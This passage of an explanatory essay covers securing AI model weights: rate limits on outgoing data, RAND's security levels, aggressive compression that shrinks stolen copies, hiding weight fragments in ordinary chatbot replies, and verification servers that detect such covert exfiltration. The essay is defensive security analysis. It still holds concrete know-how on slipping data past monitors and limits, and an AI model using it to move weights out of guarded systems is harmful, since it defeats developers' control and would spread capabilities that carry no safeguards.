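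Meta and Mistral had each given the weights to people outside the company, so nobody needed to break encryption or steal a cloud role's credentials to leak them. Stricter storage at either company would not have helped. The companies could have prevented the leaks by letting recipients use the model without giving them the weights, or perhaps by sending encrypted weights that only an approved program on the recipient's machine could decrypt.

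In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. No theft of the model's weights was reported. A company can cut off such users, but Meta could not recall LLaMA's weights after they leaked.

### Limits on outgoing data

A company can't hide the weights from a program that has to calculate with them, but it can restrict how fast data leaves the building. For weights of S bytes and a connection that carries r bits a second, copying takes:

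- t = 8S / r

Copying out the two-terabyte checkpoint (1.6 × 10^13 bits) takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. The slower connection gives the security team more time to notice, but this helps only if someone is watching. Capital One took almost four months to learn that its data had been stolen.

RAND's level 4 would go much further and limit all outgoing data to something like 5 per cent of the weights' size a year. For this checkpoint, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. RAND wants hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to enforce the limit so that a thief with full control of the servers can't raise it.

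RAND gives the example of limiting researchers who run their own code on the weights to 1 GB a month each, with no more than 50 such accounts. A thief who took over all 50 would need 40 months to copy the full checkpoint.

The limit has to cover every route to a readable copy. A thief with the inference server's role could download a readable checkpoint directly from S3, bypassing the restricted connection, unless the company has limited the role to its own network or encrypted the checkpoint before upload. A data limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, which is why RAND's level 4 bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines.

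### How smaller copies shorten the transfer

A thief may not need the full file. The example checkpoint uses 16 bits for each weight, but models often work well with four. RAND therefore advises companies to base their limits on a four-bit copy and add a margin. Many large models consist partly of separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

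Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that thieves could compress weights much further than ordinary users do, because thieves don't need the compressed model to run quickly and can spend time and money restoring it afterwards. The researchers estimate that copies could be 16 to 100 times smaller than the original.

| Copy of the checkpoint | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 100 GB a year |
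|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 20 years |
| Four bits per weight | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 5 years |
| 16 times smaller | 125 GB | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 15 months |
| 100 times smaller | 20 GB | 16 seconds | 27 minutes | 10 weeks |

The evidence is better for the third row than for the last. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to a sixteenth of its size and retrained it briefly. It then scored 54.9 per cent on a standard knowledge test, against 56.5 for the original. A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, falling from 70.5 to 48.5 when compressed to about a tenth of its size, though the researchers had retrained it on much less text. The estimate of 100 comes from a larger model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers did not fully test whether that model still worked.

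Thieves may do better than these experiments did. RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. That lowers the example's yearly limit from 100 GB to 10 GB, and even the smallest copy in the table would then take two years to steal.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but the gain was only 3 to 10 per cent. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when a company made each copy. The watermark survived further training, although they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. It could help a company find out which copy leaked, but it can't prevent a theft.

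### The problem of a popular service

Strict limits suit a research system better than a public chatbot. Brown and colleagues assume an average user receives about ten pages of text (30 KB) a day. At that rate, a limit of 100 GB a year would cover only about 9,000 users. With 100 million users, the text alone would total 3 TB a day, more than the whole checkpoint.

One remedy is to send less data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) recommends compressing the answers, since text generally compresses much better than weights do. For the most capable models, it suggests using a weaker model that sends the strong one questions with very short answers and then writes the reply to the user, so the strong model's server would need to send out very little.

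Another is to check that the answers are genuine, because a thief who controls a server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second, separately secured server for this. A language model picks each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. The second server runs the same model with the same question and seed, then compares its result with the first server's reply. A reply that carries hidden data will contain tokens that an uncompromised server would probably not have picked.

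Small rounding differences between machines cause some innocent mismatches, so a careful thief could still hide a little data among them. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the share of traffic a thief could use to less than 0.5 per cent. Stealing a 1 TB model that sends out 1,000 GB a day would then take more than 200 days, up from about one.

At the same rates, the two-terabyte checkpoint would take over 400 days, but a copy 16 times smaller would take about 25, so the company would still need to notice the intruder within weeks. The checking server also needs plaintext weights, which adds another reader. However, it can run a fixed program and only has to report whether the answers match.

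Delaying a theft has some value even if the thief eventually succeeds, because models become outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the RAND study, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a rival could train an equally good model two years later with an eighth of the original computing. A thief who needs two years to copy the weights might do better to train a new model.

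RAND's experts were as divided on limits on outgoing data as they were on the number of readers. Some called the limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups may be right about different systems, because a limit that hardly affects researchers reading short results would shut down a service that produces video.

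### What the restrictions cost

Restricting access to the weights mostly burdens the people who build and study models. At RAND's level 4, a change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that several people can object to it. Popular machine-learning software probably would not pass the required security review, because it depends on so much outside code. A company would have to secure that software or write its own.

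Training across several sites would suffer most. Under the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, each weight enclave must fit in one facility, and anything too large for the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted disks. Machines normally have to exchange results constantly during training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day by disk, but they call this speculative and acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible.

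The other consideration is the cost of the model. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief would pay only to run the stolen copy, and could use it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. If a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a company that weighs only its own losses will probably spend too little on protection.

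Research methods are valuable too, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that they can't be kept on a few guarded servers, because they exist in code, documents and employees' heads. A rival who learns the methods still has to pay for training, but could avoid years of research. A company may therefore gain less than it expects from securing its weights if its methods leak. Restrictions on methods also interfere with daily work more than restrictions on weights do, since they affect conversations and travel as well as computer access.

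The case for strictly limiting which people and programs can read the weights is strongest when a company uses a model mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues have this situation in mind, and expect such models to earn more by speeding up research than by answering the public. Far less text has to leave the building when a model is used this way. Much of the research also needs only the model's answers. This includes experiments that the model designs and runs, which the draft standard places outside the weight enclaves. The enclaves would still have to admit new code for training and interpretability, and the people who approve that code could let in a thief's program by mistake.
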